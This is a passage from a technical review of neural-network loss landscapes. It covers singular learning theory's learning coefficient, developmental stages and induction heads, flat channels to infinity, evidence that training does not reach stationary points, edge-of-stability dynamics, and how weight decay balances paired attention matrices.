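| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and predictions improved late in the text |

No major change was found after step 17,000. Five runs with different random starts all went through the first four stages. The heads of the induction circuit began to work together before step 6,500, when neither their attention patterns nor the model's outputs showed any sign of a circuit.

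The team repeated the analysis on a transformer with about 50,000 weights, trained to fit linear functions from examples in its input. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace (the sum of all its eigenvalues) showed only one of the four stage boundaries. The LLC therefore provides information that these curvature measures miss, though two of the boundaries were also clearly visible in the loss.

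These matches between stages and circuits are suggestive, but they do not show that degeneracy causes the circuits to form. The position of a stage boundary depends on how much the researchers smooth the curve and how flat they require it to be. A stage can also contain several changes, and researchers chose the measurements they used to interpret it. Hoogland and colleagues present the results as two case studies and call for work that tests causation.

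The LLC also fell during some stages, including the stage when previous-token heads formed. In the smaller transformer, it fell sharply as many weights in the normalization layers went to zero, which made the output insensitive to other weights. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the fall. Neither saddle-to-saddle learning nor the usual Bayesian examples predict that a network will simplify in this way, but the free-energy formula allows it, since a lower LLC at the same loss also lowers the free energy.

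### From the whole network to its parts

A single number for the whole network cannot show which part has changed. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of sampling to study individual attention heads. They estimated how a quantity tied to each head would respond if the training data shifted slightly, for example towards computer code or legal text. In a transformer with 3 million weights, the pattern of responses separated the induction heads from heads that handle common sequences of tokens.

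*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. For each of 780,000 tokens in context, the study estimated how every attention head would respond if that token became slightly more common in its context. Tokens with similar responses formed 510 interpretable clusters, such as words that start a sentence, exponents in mathematical code and commas in lists of email addresses. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Half of them matched features that sparse autoencoders, a separate interpretability tool, had found in a 70-million-weight model from the same family.

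The match with an independent method is good evidence that the clusters reflect something the models have learned. A cluster is a group of tokens that the heads respond to similarly, but it does not show what the heads compute or how they pass information to each other, so it is not enough to identify a circuit. Levine reports that related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a model with more than a billion weights, and calls the validation of this line of research preliminary.

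### Removing the flat directions

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) see degeneracy mainly as an obstacle to finding circuits. Many weights can change without affecting the computation, so their values may obscure it. They propose describing the network in a way that these changes don't affect.

They identify three sources of such freedom:

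- **Dependent activations.** Suppose a layer's third activation always equals the sum of the first two. A neuron in the next layer can then add 1 to its weights for the first two and subtract 1 from its weight for the third without changing its output.
- **Dependent gradients.** The signals passed back to a layer may have a similar redundancy, which allows compensating changes in the weights that produce its outputs.
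- **Matching neurons.** Two ReLU neurons may be active on exactly the same examples, which allows the network to redistribute their work.

At a stationary point, weight decay already removes the freedom in the first case. Each row of a weight matrix must then be a combination of the matrix's training inputs, and the change in the example is perpendicular to all of them. Real networks are rarely at such a point, so Bushnaq and colleagues developed the interaction basis, a change of coordinates that removes the first two kinds of freedom directly. They give some evidence that features interact more sparsely in these coordinates, which would make circuits easier to read. They also give what they call a heuristic argument that networks made of separate modules should be more degenerate.

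Bushnaq and colleagues also criticise the LLC in detail as a tool for interpretability. One objection is that networks with equal loss can behave differently. Unless a network already has the lowest possible loss, changing its weights can improve some answers and worsen others while the average stays the same. The LLC would not register this change, even though the network now computes a different function. They propose replacing the training loss with a "behavioral loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and the original. This loss is zero at the current weights, so they are always a minimum of it, even in the middle of training.

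The behavioral loss makes it possible to measure degeneracy at weights that are not a minimum of the training loss, because every setting of the weights is a minimum of its own behavioral loss. For the same reason, the measure cannot explain why training stopped at one setting instead of another. It describes how much the weights can vary without changing the function the network has already learned.

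Another objection is that in the limit of very small ε, only exact degeneracy counts. For the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.0002. The volume of weights with loss below ε grows roughly as ε^¼ when ε is well above 0.0002, and as ε^½ when it is well below. If differences of 0.0002 are noise from unfinished training, the exponent ¼ is more useful. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure the exponent at a chosen loss level, but how to choose that level is still an open problem.

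### Equal degeneracy, different computations

Two networks can have the same LLC and compute different things. In the toy model, the hexagon represents all six features, while the pentagon with a constant guess represents five. Both have an LLC of 8.5, though their losses differ. In modular addition with a prime modulus and every pair in the training data, relabelling the numbers turns a network that uses frequency 1 into one that uses frequency 2. This only reorders the weights, so both networks have the same loss and the same LLC. Degeneracy therefore cannot explain why one run learns frequency 1 and another frequency 2.

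Degeneracy might still explain why networks learn Fourier circuits at all. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact local learning coefficients (LLCs) for some networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons, and treats grokking as a choice between solutions with similar loss. But even for networks of this kind, Levine lists it as an open question whether the solutions with the smallest LLC must be Fourier circuits. The smallest case that would help answer it is addition modulo 5 with nine neurons.

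Special structure can also leave the LLC unchanged. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) studies the set of functions that a polynomial network can compute. Some singular points of this set do not come from a smaller architecture. Graziani proves that at some of these points the LLC is half the number of weights left after subtracting the network's symmetries, although one would expect it to drop at a singular point.

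Supporters can reply that the LLC was never meant to identify a circuit by itself. Hoogland and colleagues use it to detect changes without knowing what to look for, then rely on other methods to interpret them. Timaeus, a research group behind much of this work, argues that the loss landscape and the optimizer together determine which algorithms a model learns. That claim is easier to defend than one about degeneracy alone, but making predictions from it requires an account of the optimizer, which the Bayesian theory does not supply.

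### Channels without a finite minimum

All these methods examine a point and its surroundings, but training may be moving toward a solution that no finite weights can reach. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found such cases near the lines of stationary points that Fukumizu and Amari obtained by splitting a neuron. Between 10 and 30 per cent of runs got stuck on these lines in small networks without biases, but almost none did when the neurons had biases. However, long channels ran alongside the lines, and in these the loss kept falling very slowly.

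In a channel, the incoming weights of two neurons become more and more alike while their outgoing weights grow in opposite directions. Suppose the incoming weights are 1.01 and 0.99 and the outgoing weights are 50 and −50. With σ as the activation function, the pair computes

50σ(1.01x) − 50σ(0.99x) ≈ x · σ′(x)

where σ′ is the slope of σ. Bringing the incoming weights closer together and enlarging the outgoing ones improves the approximation. In the limit, the pair can act as a gated linear unit, in which σ′ controls how much of a linear signal passes through. An ordinary layer thus acquires a component that nobody built into it, and that it can only approximate with finite weights.

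If ε is half the distance between the incoming weights, the extra loss compared with the limit is proportional to ε². The outgoing weights grow as 1/ε, so the slope along the channel falls as ε³. Making the outgoing weights ten times larger makes the slope 1,000 times smaller. Even precise solvers for gradient flow never got 1/ε above a few hundred in reasonable computing time. In a four-weight example, stochastic gradient descent and Adam easily found the entrance to the channel but then got stuck, so the result looked like an ordinary flat minimum. The gradient along a channel can be tiny even though there is no stationary point nearby, and there is no minimum to which the LLC applies.

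Martinelli and colleagues found channels in networks with up to three hidden layers and several smooth activation functions. Channels were more common when the target function was rough, and the losses in them were similar to those at finite minima. The researchers expect large models to have channels too, but did not measure how often they occur there. They also left open whether ReLU networks have them.

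Weight decay keeps the outgoing weights from growing to infinity by penalizing large weights. If the extra loss is ε² and the outgoing weights are ±1/(2ε), a weight decay of λ adds λ/(4ε²) for those two weights. The total is lowest at ε = (λ/4)^(1/4). For λ = 0.0001, this gives ε ≈ 0.07 and outgoing weights of about ±7. Training can then approach a stationary point at finite weights, where the pair only approximates the gated unit.

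## Measurements of whether training reaches a stationary point

Weight decay gives the channels a minimum at finite weights, but training may not get close to it. In *Stuck in a What?*, Lipton (2016) reported an early sign that weights might not settle at all, after training a network with about 820,000 weights to recognize handwritten digits. By epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), every run had zero training error, but the weights kept moving for the remaining 100 epochs. Lipton measured the distance they moved, not the gradient. Weights can move a long way along a valley of minima where the gradient is almost zero, so the distance alone does not show whether training reached a stationary point.

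### Gradient norms in large runs

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, measured the gradient norm (the length of the gradient) while training ResNet-101, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs for the usual 90 epochs. They cut the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs. Within each 30-epoch period, the loss levelled off but the gradient norm stayed roughly the same.

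To check whether the runs were too short, they also tried constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and extended the run at 0.01 to 300 epochs. The loss did not clearly improve after about epoch 50, and the gradient norm still did not approach zero. Smaller learning rates gave larger gradients. They saw the same behavior when they trained the language model Transformer-XL on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103.

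Computing the gradient over all of ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues estimated it from random samples. Sampling error makes the estimated gradient longer on average, so small samples overstate the norm. In one check, the estimated norm fell from 2.68 with a few hundred images to 0.70 with about 160,000. The last two doublings of the sample lowered it only from 0.72 to 0.70, so sampling error explains little of the remaining norm.

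The measured gradient is that of the data loss alone, without weight decay. At a stationary point of the loss with weight decay, this gradient has length λ times the norm of the weights, so a nonzero value does not rule out a stationary point. But 0.70 is too large for weight decay to account for. With λ = 0.0001, a common setting for ImageNet, the weights would need a norm of 7,000. ResNet-101 has about 45 million weights, so a typical weight would need a magnitude of about 1, while trained weights in such networks are mostly below 0.1.

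On CIFAR-10 the measured gradient norm did fall to zero, though the measurement could not distinguish zero from the small data gradient that would balance weight decay. Zhang and colleagues expected the drop because a network can fit that small data set almost perfectly, and with cross-entropy a loss near zero forces the gradient to be small if the weights stay bounded. FACT, the formula for the feature matrix at a stationary point, scored well on networks that were also small and had nearly fitted their data.

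The gradient can even grow in longer language-model runs. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a model with 120 million weights on 200 billion tokens, and its gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. A run of 10 billion tokens is too short to show the effect. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, found that the attention heads' query, key and value matrices in a model with 1.2 billion weights shrank as the learning rate fell, and their gradients grew.

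These two results are weaker evidence about stationary points than the ImageNet measurements. Neither study's gradients include weight decay. Defazio's gradients also come from single batches, as gradients logged during training normally do, so they would be nonzero even at a minimum of the average loss. Defazio attributes their size mostly to noise and normalization layers. A doubling shows that something changed during training, but not how far the weights were from a stationary point.

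### Steps too large to settle

Near a minimum with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step lands farther away, on the opposite side of the minimum.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the function 100·sin θ₁·sin θ₂, whose curvature is 100 in every direction at every minimum. With η = 0.01 the factor is 0, and gradient descent converges almost at once. With η = 0.04 the factor is −3, and after 2,000 steps the weights were still jumping among a few points. The gradient had not vanished, although the loss averaged over time had converged.

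All the minima of this function are equally sharp, so gradient descent with large steps cannot settle at any of them. Networks often have some minima that are flatter than others. For example, with a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent on the two-weight network without weight decay can settle at (1, 1) but not at (100, 0.01), where the sharpness (the largest curvature) is far above the limit of 200.

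Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, proved a general version of this limit. Under mild technical conditions, gradient descent from almost any starting point does not converge to a stationary point with sharpness above 2/η. They also used the loss (θ₁·tanh θ₂)² to show how gradient descent can find a flatter stationary point. This loss has minima along the line θ₂ = 0, with sharpness 2θ₁². They started near the minimum at θ₁ = 13, where the sharpness is 338, with a learning rate for which 2/η is 150. The weights moved along the valley around this line until the sharpness was about 150, and then settled. Without the tanh, gradient descent diverged from the same starting point.

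Networks often approach this limit during training. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that, under gradient descent on the full data set, the sharpness typically rises to 2/η and then hovers there while the loss continues to fall unevenly. They called this the edge of stability. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, summarize an explanation by Alex Damian and colleagues. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Each step changes them roughly as follows:

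new x = −(1 + ηy)·x

new y = y + η(α − βx²/2)

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. When y is positive, the oscillation grows. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, y becomes negative and the oscillation shrinks.

The gradient along the sharpest direction is about 2x/η, so it is not zero while the oscillation lasts. But α also depends on the gradient in the other directions. If descent in those directions can make no further progress, α falls to zero and the oscillation can die out. The edge of stability therefore rules out sharp stationary points, but it can only delay training from reaching a flatter one.

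Not every run reaches the edge of stability. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers and learning rates from 0.0000001 to 1. At low rates, the sharpness fell below its starting value and the loss changed little. At medium rates, the sharpness rose and the loss dropped quickly. The sharpness followed the limit set by the learning rate only at high rates. The runs at the lowest rates were stable partly because they covered so little training time. Each run had 200,000 steps, which at the lowest rate amount to only 0.02 units of gradient-flow time with plain gradient descent.

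For large language models, computing the sharpness directly usually takes too much computation. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues instead measured how far the weights could move along the next update before the loss rose (*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, 2026). In GPT-style models trained with AdamW, the curvature measured this way oscillated just below the edge of stability while the learning rate was constant. It rose when the learning rate fell, because smaller steps raise the stability limit. Weight decay hardly matters here, since for plain gradient descent it only lowers the limit from 2/η to 2/η − λ.

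Kalra and colleagues also measured checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. The curvature fell early in training, then rose for the rest of it. This rise fits the edge-of-stability account, since the learning rate was falling, but it does not show that the model was at the limit.

### Noise from small batches

Even with steps small enough to be stable, random batches keep the weights moving. Take the two-weight network with λ = 0.1 and its two examples, with targets 0.5 and 1.5, and draw one at random for each step. At either minimum, the noise in the gradient lies along the sharpest direction, where its variance is σ² = 0.45 and the curvature is h = 1.8. After many steps, the mean square of the full gradient is approximately

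ηhσ² / (2 − ηh)

A typical full gradient is therefore about 0.21 for a learning rate of 0.1, and about 0.064 for 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues derived a similar relation for the point in training where the average loss stops changing. At that point, the decrease in loss from following the gradient must equal the increase from overshooting. The squared gradient norm is therefore proportional to the product of the learning rate, the curvature along the step and the mean squared size of the batch gradients. They present the argument as heuristic, but it helps explain why small learning rates did not produce small gradients on ImageNet. In the two-weight network, curvature and noise are nearly fixed near the minimum, so lowering the learning rate shrinks the gradient. In the ImageNet runs, both increased as the learning rate fell, although the sharpness estimates varied widely.

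In the equations for the edge of stability, noise also makes training settle at a sharpness below 2/η, because it adds to the oscillation x. Liao and colleagues calculate the gap as ηβσ²/(4α), so smaller batches, which are noisier, should lead to flatter regions. Their measurements on small image classifiers agreed with the formula. A run can therefore still be at the edge of stability when its sharpness is below 2/η. With small batches, the quantity that settles at 2/η is the average curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient.

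### Training that stops while the loss is falling

Developers of language models usually train on each piece of text about once and stop when the planned number of tokens runs out. OLMo-2 7B's developers ended its main training stage early, at 4 trillion tokens, although the learning-rate schedule for that stage assumed 5 trillion.

An experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how long the loss can go on improving. They trained a model with 130 million weights on between 1 and 128 billion tokens, choosing the best learning rate for each amount. With Muon, an alternative to AdamW, the best losses fitted the curve

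loss = 3.079 + A/Nᵖ

where N is the number of tokens, and A and p are positive constants. The curve never reaches its floor of 3.079. Even with almost 1,000 tokens for every weight, more data would still have lowered the loss.

The gradient could still have been small. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient norm, so a norm of only 0.01 is enough to lower the loss by 0.0001 per unit of time. A slowly falling loss shows that training has not finished, but it is weak evidence about the size of the gradient.

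The weights can also stop moving at the end of a run without being at a stationary point. In OLMo-2's second stage, the learning rate fell to zero, which stops the weights whatever the gradient is.

### Normalization leaves weight decay unopposed

Smaller steps, larger batches and longer training could in principle reduce all these obstacles. Normalization layers create one that would remain. A normalization layer rescales its input to a standard size. If a weight matrix W feeds directly into such a layer, multiplying W by any positive number c leaves the network's output unchanged:

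data loss at cW = data loss at W

Differentiating both sides with respect to c, at c = 1, gives

⟨∇L_data, W⟩ = 0

The brackets mean that we multiply each entry of the gradient by the corresponding weight and add up the results. The data gradient is therefore perpendicular to the weights. But the gradient of the weight-decay penalty is λW, which points exactly along them. Perpendicular vectors cannot cancel, and the squared length of their sum is

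‖∇L_data‖² + λ²‖W‖²

This is zero only if W is zero. Ahn and colleagues used this argument to prove that, with weight decay, no stationary point has nonzero scale-invariant weights.

A small example shows what happens instead. Let r be the length of the weight vector (w₁, w₂), and let the loss be

1 − w₁/r + (λ/2)r²

The data loss is lowest when the weight vector points along the positive w₁ axis. Weight decay then shrinks the vector's length r, which raises the curvature perpendicular to the vector, about 1/r². When r² falls below about η/2, where η is the learning rate, the steps become unstable. A step perpendicular to the vector always lengthens it, so the instability increases r, and then weight decay shrinks it again.

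This argument applies exactly to few individual matrices in transformers. Some models normalize the queries and keys immediately after computing them, which makes the query and key matrices scale-invariant. Most other matrices come after a normalization layer rather than before one. Wen and colleagues describe many matrices in language models as only approximately scale-invariant.

But the proposition also applies to groups of weights that we rescale together. In a common transformer design, every layer reads a normalized copy of a running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that sum. If we multiply the token embeddings and all the weights that write to the stream by c, the sum is also multiplied by c, but normalization removes that factor before any layer reads the sum, so the predictions stay the same.

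At a stationary point of the loss with weight decay, all the decayed matrices that write to the residual stream must therefore be zero. Every attention head would write nothing, so no induction head could exist there. This conclusion requires a normalization layer before the final prediction and an output matrix separate from the embeddings. The derivation also omits a small constant in real normalization layers.

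That constant, ε, prevents division by zero. The layer may divide its input x by ‖x‖ + ε instead of ‖x‖, so larger weights increase the output very slightly, which can be enough to balance weight decay. Ahn and colleagues argue that the resulting stationary points exist only where the layer's input has shrunk to about ε, and that their sharpness is around 1/ε, far higher than normal step sizes allow.

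If ε is added to the two-weight example, a stationary point that training can reach may exist, but reaching it could take a very long time. With ε = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, the stationary point is at r ≈ 0.046 and has a sharpness of about 460, so the learning rate would have to be below about 0.0043 for training to be stable there. With λ = 0.0001, the point moves to r ≈ 0.46 and its sharpness falls to about 4.6. A learning rate of 0.1 is then stable, but weight decay would need about 70,000 steps to halve the weights.

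### Why shrinking weights have growing gradients

Scale invariance also explains most of the late growth in Defazio's gradients. Halving scale-invariant weights leaves the output unchanged but doubles their gradient, because a step of the same size now turns them twice as far. For stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, the perpendicular batch gradient g changes the norm of the weights according to

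‖new W‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖W‖² + η²‖g‖²

If growth and shrinkage balance, so that the norm stays constant, then leaving out a tiny term gives

‖g‖ / ‖W‖ = √(2λ/η)

Defazio checked this on ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-101, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. The formula gives a ratio of about 0.045 for these settings. The layers' ratios differed at first but quickly converged to the predicted value.

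When the learning rate falls a hundredfold, the predicted ratio rises tenfold, but the weights change too slowly for the actual ratio to rise that much. Defazio therefore reduced weight decay in proportion to the learning rate. In the language model, this removed most of the late increase in the gradient norm and lowered the loss, even though transformers only loosely satisfy the assumptions behind the prediction.

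The ratio would be the same if the batch gradients were pure noise around a full gradient of zero, so it does not measure the distance to a stationary point of the data loss. Gradients can also shrink without the network getting closer to a solution. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, note that scale-invariant weights keep growing without weight decay. Their gradients can then shrink because the weights have a larger norm.

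### The resulting error in FACT

How much does a leftover gradient matter for FACT? Multiplying the gradient of the full loss L, which includes weight decay, by Wᵀ and dividing by λ gives the exact error:

WᵀW − FACT = (1/λ)Wᵀ∇L

Here "FACT" stands for the right side of the theorem's equation. In the two-weight network with λ = 0.1 and w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, the left side for the lower weight is 0.25 − 1.875 = −1.625. The slope for that weight is −0.325, so the right side is 0.5 × (−0.325)/0.1, which is also −1.625.

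Because FACT divides by λ, it is reliably accurate only if the gradient is small compared with λ‖W‖. Even if a typical weight in ResNet-101 were as large as 0.1, λ‖W‖ would be only about 0.07, a tenth of the data gradient in the ImageNet check. The error could still be small if Wᵀ mapped most of the gradient to zero, which cannot be determined from the gradient's norm alone.

For scale-invariant weights, the two sides of FACT can never be equal, however long training continues. The diagonal entries of WᵀW add up to the sum of the squared weights, while those on the other side add up to −⟨∇L_data, W⟩/λ, which is zero because the data gradient is perpendicular to the weights. The two matrices may still have similar patterns.

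The gradient norms from the large runs leave out weight decay, so none of them can be used directly in the error formula. Anyone with a checkpoint could compute the right quantity for each layer by averaging the data gradient over a large sample and adding the weight decay term, λW.

### Searching for stationary points directly

Measurements along a training run do not show whether there are stationary points nearby. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (2020), Frye, Simon and colleagues searched for them, starting from points taken from ordinary training runs. They used an algorithm designed to reduce the gradient norm instead of the loss, so it can find saddles as well as minima.

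The method worked very well on a linear network, whose stationary points are known exactly. It did much worse on a small nonlinear network that compressed and reconstructed 4×4-pixel images of digits. Of 100 searches, 14 ended with a squared gradient norm below 10⁻¹⁰, the cutoff for a likely stationary point. Another 28 ended above the cutoff in what Frye and colleagues call gradient-flat regions.

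At a gradient-flat point, multiplying the Hessian by the gradient gives zero, so a small move along the gradient hardly changes the gradient. A simplified version of their example is the loss x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x, which has slope x³ − 6x + 9 and curvature 3x² − 6. At x = √2 the curvature is zero but the slope is about 3.34, and the slope is slightly larger on either side. An algorithm that only minimizes the size of the slope can get stuck there, while gradient descent with small steps would continue to the minimum at x = −3.

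These regions make a small gradient norm hard to interpret. One search ended in such a region with a squared gradient norm of 0.00002, lower than any value during ordinary training of the same network. In his thesis, *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions*, Frye (2020) concludes that two well-known earlier studies of stationary points appear to have described gradient-flat points instead. The 14 successful searches did not find useful solutions either, because the points they found had the same loss as a network with all its weights at zero.

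The reconstruction network had no weight decay, so the search used the gradient of the data loss alone. Frye and colleagues also tested classifiers with weight decay, because without it cross-entropy can have stationary points only at infinity. One classifier had to memorize random labels for 50 images. In 33 of 50 searches, the squared gradient norm stayed above 10⁻⁸. The searches did find a poor local minimum with a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing between the two labels.

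A failed search does not show that stationary points are absent, and these networks were tiny. Frye and colleagues expect gradient-flat regions to be more common in larger networks, whose Hessians tend to have more directions of zero curvature, but they did not test larger networks.

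## Regularities that hold without a stationary point

Most equations derived by setting the gradient to zero fail when it is not zero. A few still hold because the data gradient cancels out of them. Other regularities appear when noise and weight decay balance each other while the weights keep moving.

### Two matrices that act through their product

An attention head has a query matrix, which determines what the current position looks for, and a key matrix, which determines what earlier positions offer. In a basic transformer, these two matrices affect the output only through their product. The same is true of the value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies. Call either pair A and B, with product ABᵀ, and write G for minus the gradient of the data loss with respect to that product. Gradient flow with weight decay is then

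dA/dt = GB − λA

dB/dt = GᵀA − λB

At a stationary point, λA = GB and λB = GᵀA. Multiplying λA = GB from the left by Aᵀ gives λAᵀA = AᵀGB. Transposing λB = GᵀA and multiplying from the right by B gives λBᵀB = AᵀGB. The right sides are equal, so AᵀA = BᵀB. This generalizes the equal weights of the two-weight network to matrices.

Away from a stationary point, the product rule gives

d(AᵀA)/dt = AᵀGB + BᵀGᵀA − 2λAᵀA

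d(BᵀB)/dt = AᵀGB + BᵀGᵀA − 2λBᵀB

The data terms are the same in both lines, so subtracting removes G at every moment of training:

AᵀA − BᵀB = (difference at the start) × e^(−2λt)

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) gives this derivation. It holds for any differentiable loss, whether the loss is falling or flat, and regardless of the other layers.

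When the weights of the two-weight network start at (1, 0) with λ = 0.1, the output is 0.902 by t = 5, almost its final value of 0.9, but w₁² − w₂² has only fallen from 1 to e^(−1) ≈ 0.37. The loss therefore settles well before the weights balance. If the weights start at (0.001, 0) instead, they become nearly equal while the loss is still on its plateau, because the difference of their squares starts at a millionth and the weights then grow. This happens even without weight decay, so balanced weights alone are not evidence that weight decay balanced them.

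The relation also survives noise in this example. Train on one example at a time with learning rate η, and let r be the target minus the output. Each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by exactly

(1 − ηλ)² − η²r²

With η = λ = 0.1 and targets of 0.5 and 1.5, the difference shrinks by about 2 per cent per step near the minimum. The weights therefore approach exact balance, even though each keeps fluctuating by about 0.08 around 0.949.

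For larger matrices, a finite step leaves the term η²(BᵀGᵀGB − AᵀGGᵀA), which does not necessarily shrink the difference. Kobayashi and colleagues analysed a version with noise and momentum (a running average of past gradients) and found that the difference decays exponentially, but only down to a floor.

### A penalty on singular values

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Half the sum of the squared weights of A and B equals the sum of the singular values of ABᵀ when A and B are balanced, and is larger otherwise. Weight decay on the two matrices therefore becomes a penalty on their product, equal to λ times the sum of the singular values of ABᵀ.

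This penalty pushes every singular value down with the same force, however small it already is, so weak ones reach zero. A squared penalty on a single matrix pushes small values only weakly and never removes them. Suppose the target has singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, and λ is 0.4:

| Target | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
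| Product of two matrices | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Single matrix | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Kobayashi and colleagues ran gradient descent on two 5×5 matrices with this target and several values of λ. For every positive λ, the gap between the two forms of the penalty shrank exponentially. The singular values of the product, measured after 1,000 steps, fell linearly as λ increased, and the smallest reached zero first.

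They also prove that the two penalized losses have matching local minima if the product is restricted to the ranks A and B can reach. Under gradient flow, the difference between the losses shrinks to zero exponentially fast if the weights stay bounded. The pressure towards low rank can therefore begin long before the network converges.

With AdamW, the data terms no longer cancel, because the optimizer scales each weight's gradient separately. To test whether the balance appears anyway, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to recall which token had followed a given token earlier in the sequence, a task that an induction head can solve. The difference between the paired matrices still approached zero, faster with stronger weight decay, and the rank of the products fell.

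The same effect on rank appeared in language models with 125 million weights and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Rank here is the fraction of singular values needed to make up 95 per cent of their sum. The experiments varied only the weight decay on the attention layers, so they are good evidence that weight decay lowers the rank. Weight decay also had plenty of time to act. At the language models' peak learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, it alone would halve the imbalance about every 3,500 steps, and a run of 10 billion tokens took about 100,000 steps.

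The lower rank did not clearly improve or worsen perplexity, a measure of prediction error. With a decay of 0.25 on the other layers, perplexity was 11.63 without decay on the attention layers, 11.52 with a decay of 0.1 and 11.58 with 0.25. Changing the decay on the other layers affected perplexity more.

Kobayashi and colleagues then examined the trained weights of LLaMA 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. In the first head of each layer, matching rows of the query and key matrices mostly had similar lengths, and so did matching rows and columns of the value and output matrices. Across all heads, the sum of the singular values of each pair's product almost equalled half the sum of the pair's squared weights. They conclude that training had advanced far enough for this balance to emerge, although the model was not at a stationary point.

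This evidence is weaker than it looks, and much less convincing than the experiments that varied λ. Each head's matrices have 128 rows or columns of 4,096 numbers. Two random matrices of that size whose entries have equal variance have row lengths within a few per cent of each other, and the two sums agree to within 1 per cent, so an untrained model could pass nearly the same test. LLaMA 2 also rotates its queries and keys according to their positions before comparing them, so the query and key matrices do not act only through their product.

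### Weights that move while their distribution settles

Zhang and colleagues, who measured the nonzero gradients on ImageNet, propose a weaker kind of convergence, based on invariant distributions. A probability distribution over weights is invariant if weights drawn from it at random still have the same distribution after one training update. The update may change every individual network, but the average loss stays the same.

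When gradient descent on the function 100·sin θ₁·sin θ₂ keeps jumping among a few points, the fraction of time it spends at each point settles to a constant. These fractions make up the invariant distribution. In the noisy two-weight network, the invariant distribution is concentrated in a small region around a minimum.

For fully connected networks trained with cross-entropy, random batches and weight decay, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average change in the loss per step tends to zero, without assuming that the loss is smooth. Their bound on this average over n steps is proportional to 1/√n. The main argument is that the changes over a run add up to the starting loss minus the final loss, so if the loss stays within fixed limits, the average change must approach zero as the run gets longer. Random batches add an error that also averages out.

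The hard part is showing that the weights stay bounded, and for this the theorem assumes very small starting weights. With λ = 0.0001 and four layers, the largest singular value of each matrix would have to start at about 0.01 or less. A companion theorem for networks with batch normalization, which rescales activations using the statistics of each batch, restricts only the starting scale of the final normalization layer.

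The average loss may not converge even if the average change goes to zero, since it could drift up and down ever more slowly. Zhang and colleagues cite a constructed system in which a running average never converges. For any continuous update rule on a bounded region, they prove only that the distribution of the weights visited so far approaches an invariant distribution along some sequence of ever later times. Whether it converges over the whole run when gradient descent trains a network is an open question.

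They also prove that if the weights follow an invariant distribution whose average squared gradient is not zero, a small enough learning rate lowers the average loss on the next step. This fits the familiar drop in the loss when engineers cut the learning rate, although the theorem covers only one step. None of these results restricts what the network computes, so a network in a steady state could, in principle, keep switching between two circuits.

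### Noise against weight decay

A steady state implies more about structure if the averages that stay constant describe a layer's activations. This is the approach of Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*. Let a layer turn its input a into the output h = Wa, and let g be minus the gradient of an example's loss with respect to h, so that moving h along g lowers the loss. One step of stochastic gradient descent on that example changes h by

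η(‖a‖²g − λh)

The matrix hhᵀ records which combinations of neurons are active together. Ziyin and colleagues calculate how the step changes this matrix, average over examples, and set the result to zero. If the squared length of the layer's input is always close to its average z, and E stands for the average over examples, then leaving out tiny terms gives

z(E[ghᵀ] + E[hgᵀ]) − 2λE[hhᵀ] + ηz²E[ggᵀ] = 0

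The three terms have different sources:

- **Learning**, z(E[ghᵀ] + E[hgᵀ]), is the change from moving the outputs in the direction that lowers the loss.
- **Weight decay**, −2λE[hhᵀ], shrinks the representation.
- **Noise**, ηz²E[ggᵀ], comes from the finite size of the steps. It always enlarges the representation, because random kicks in opposite directions add to the squared size of the activations instead of cancelling.

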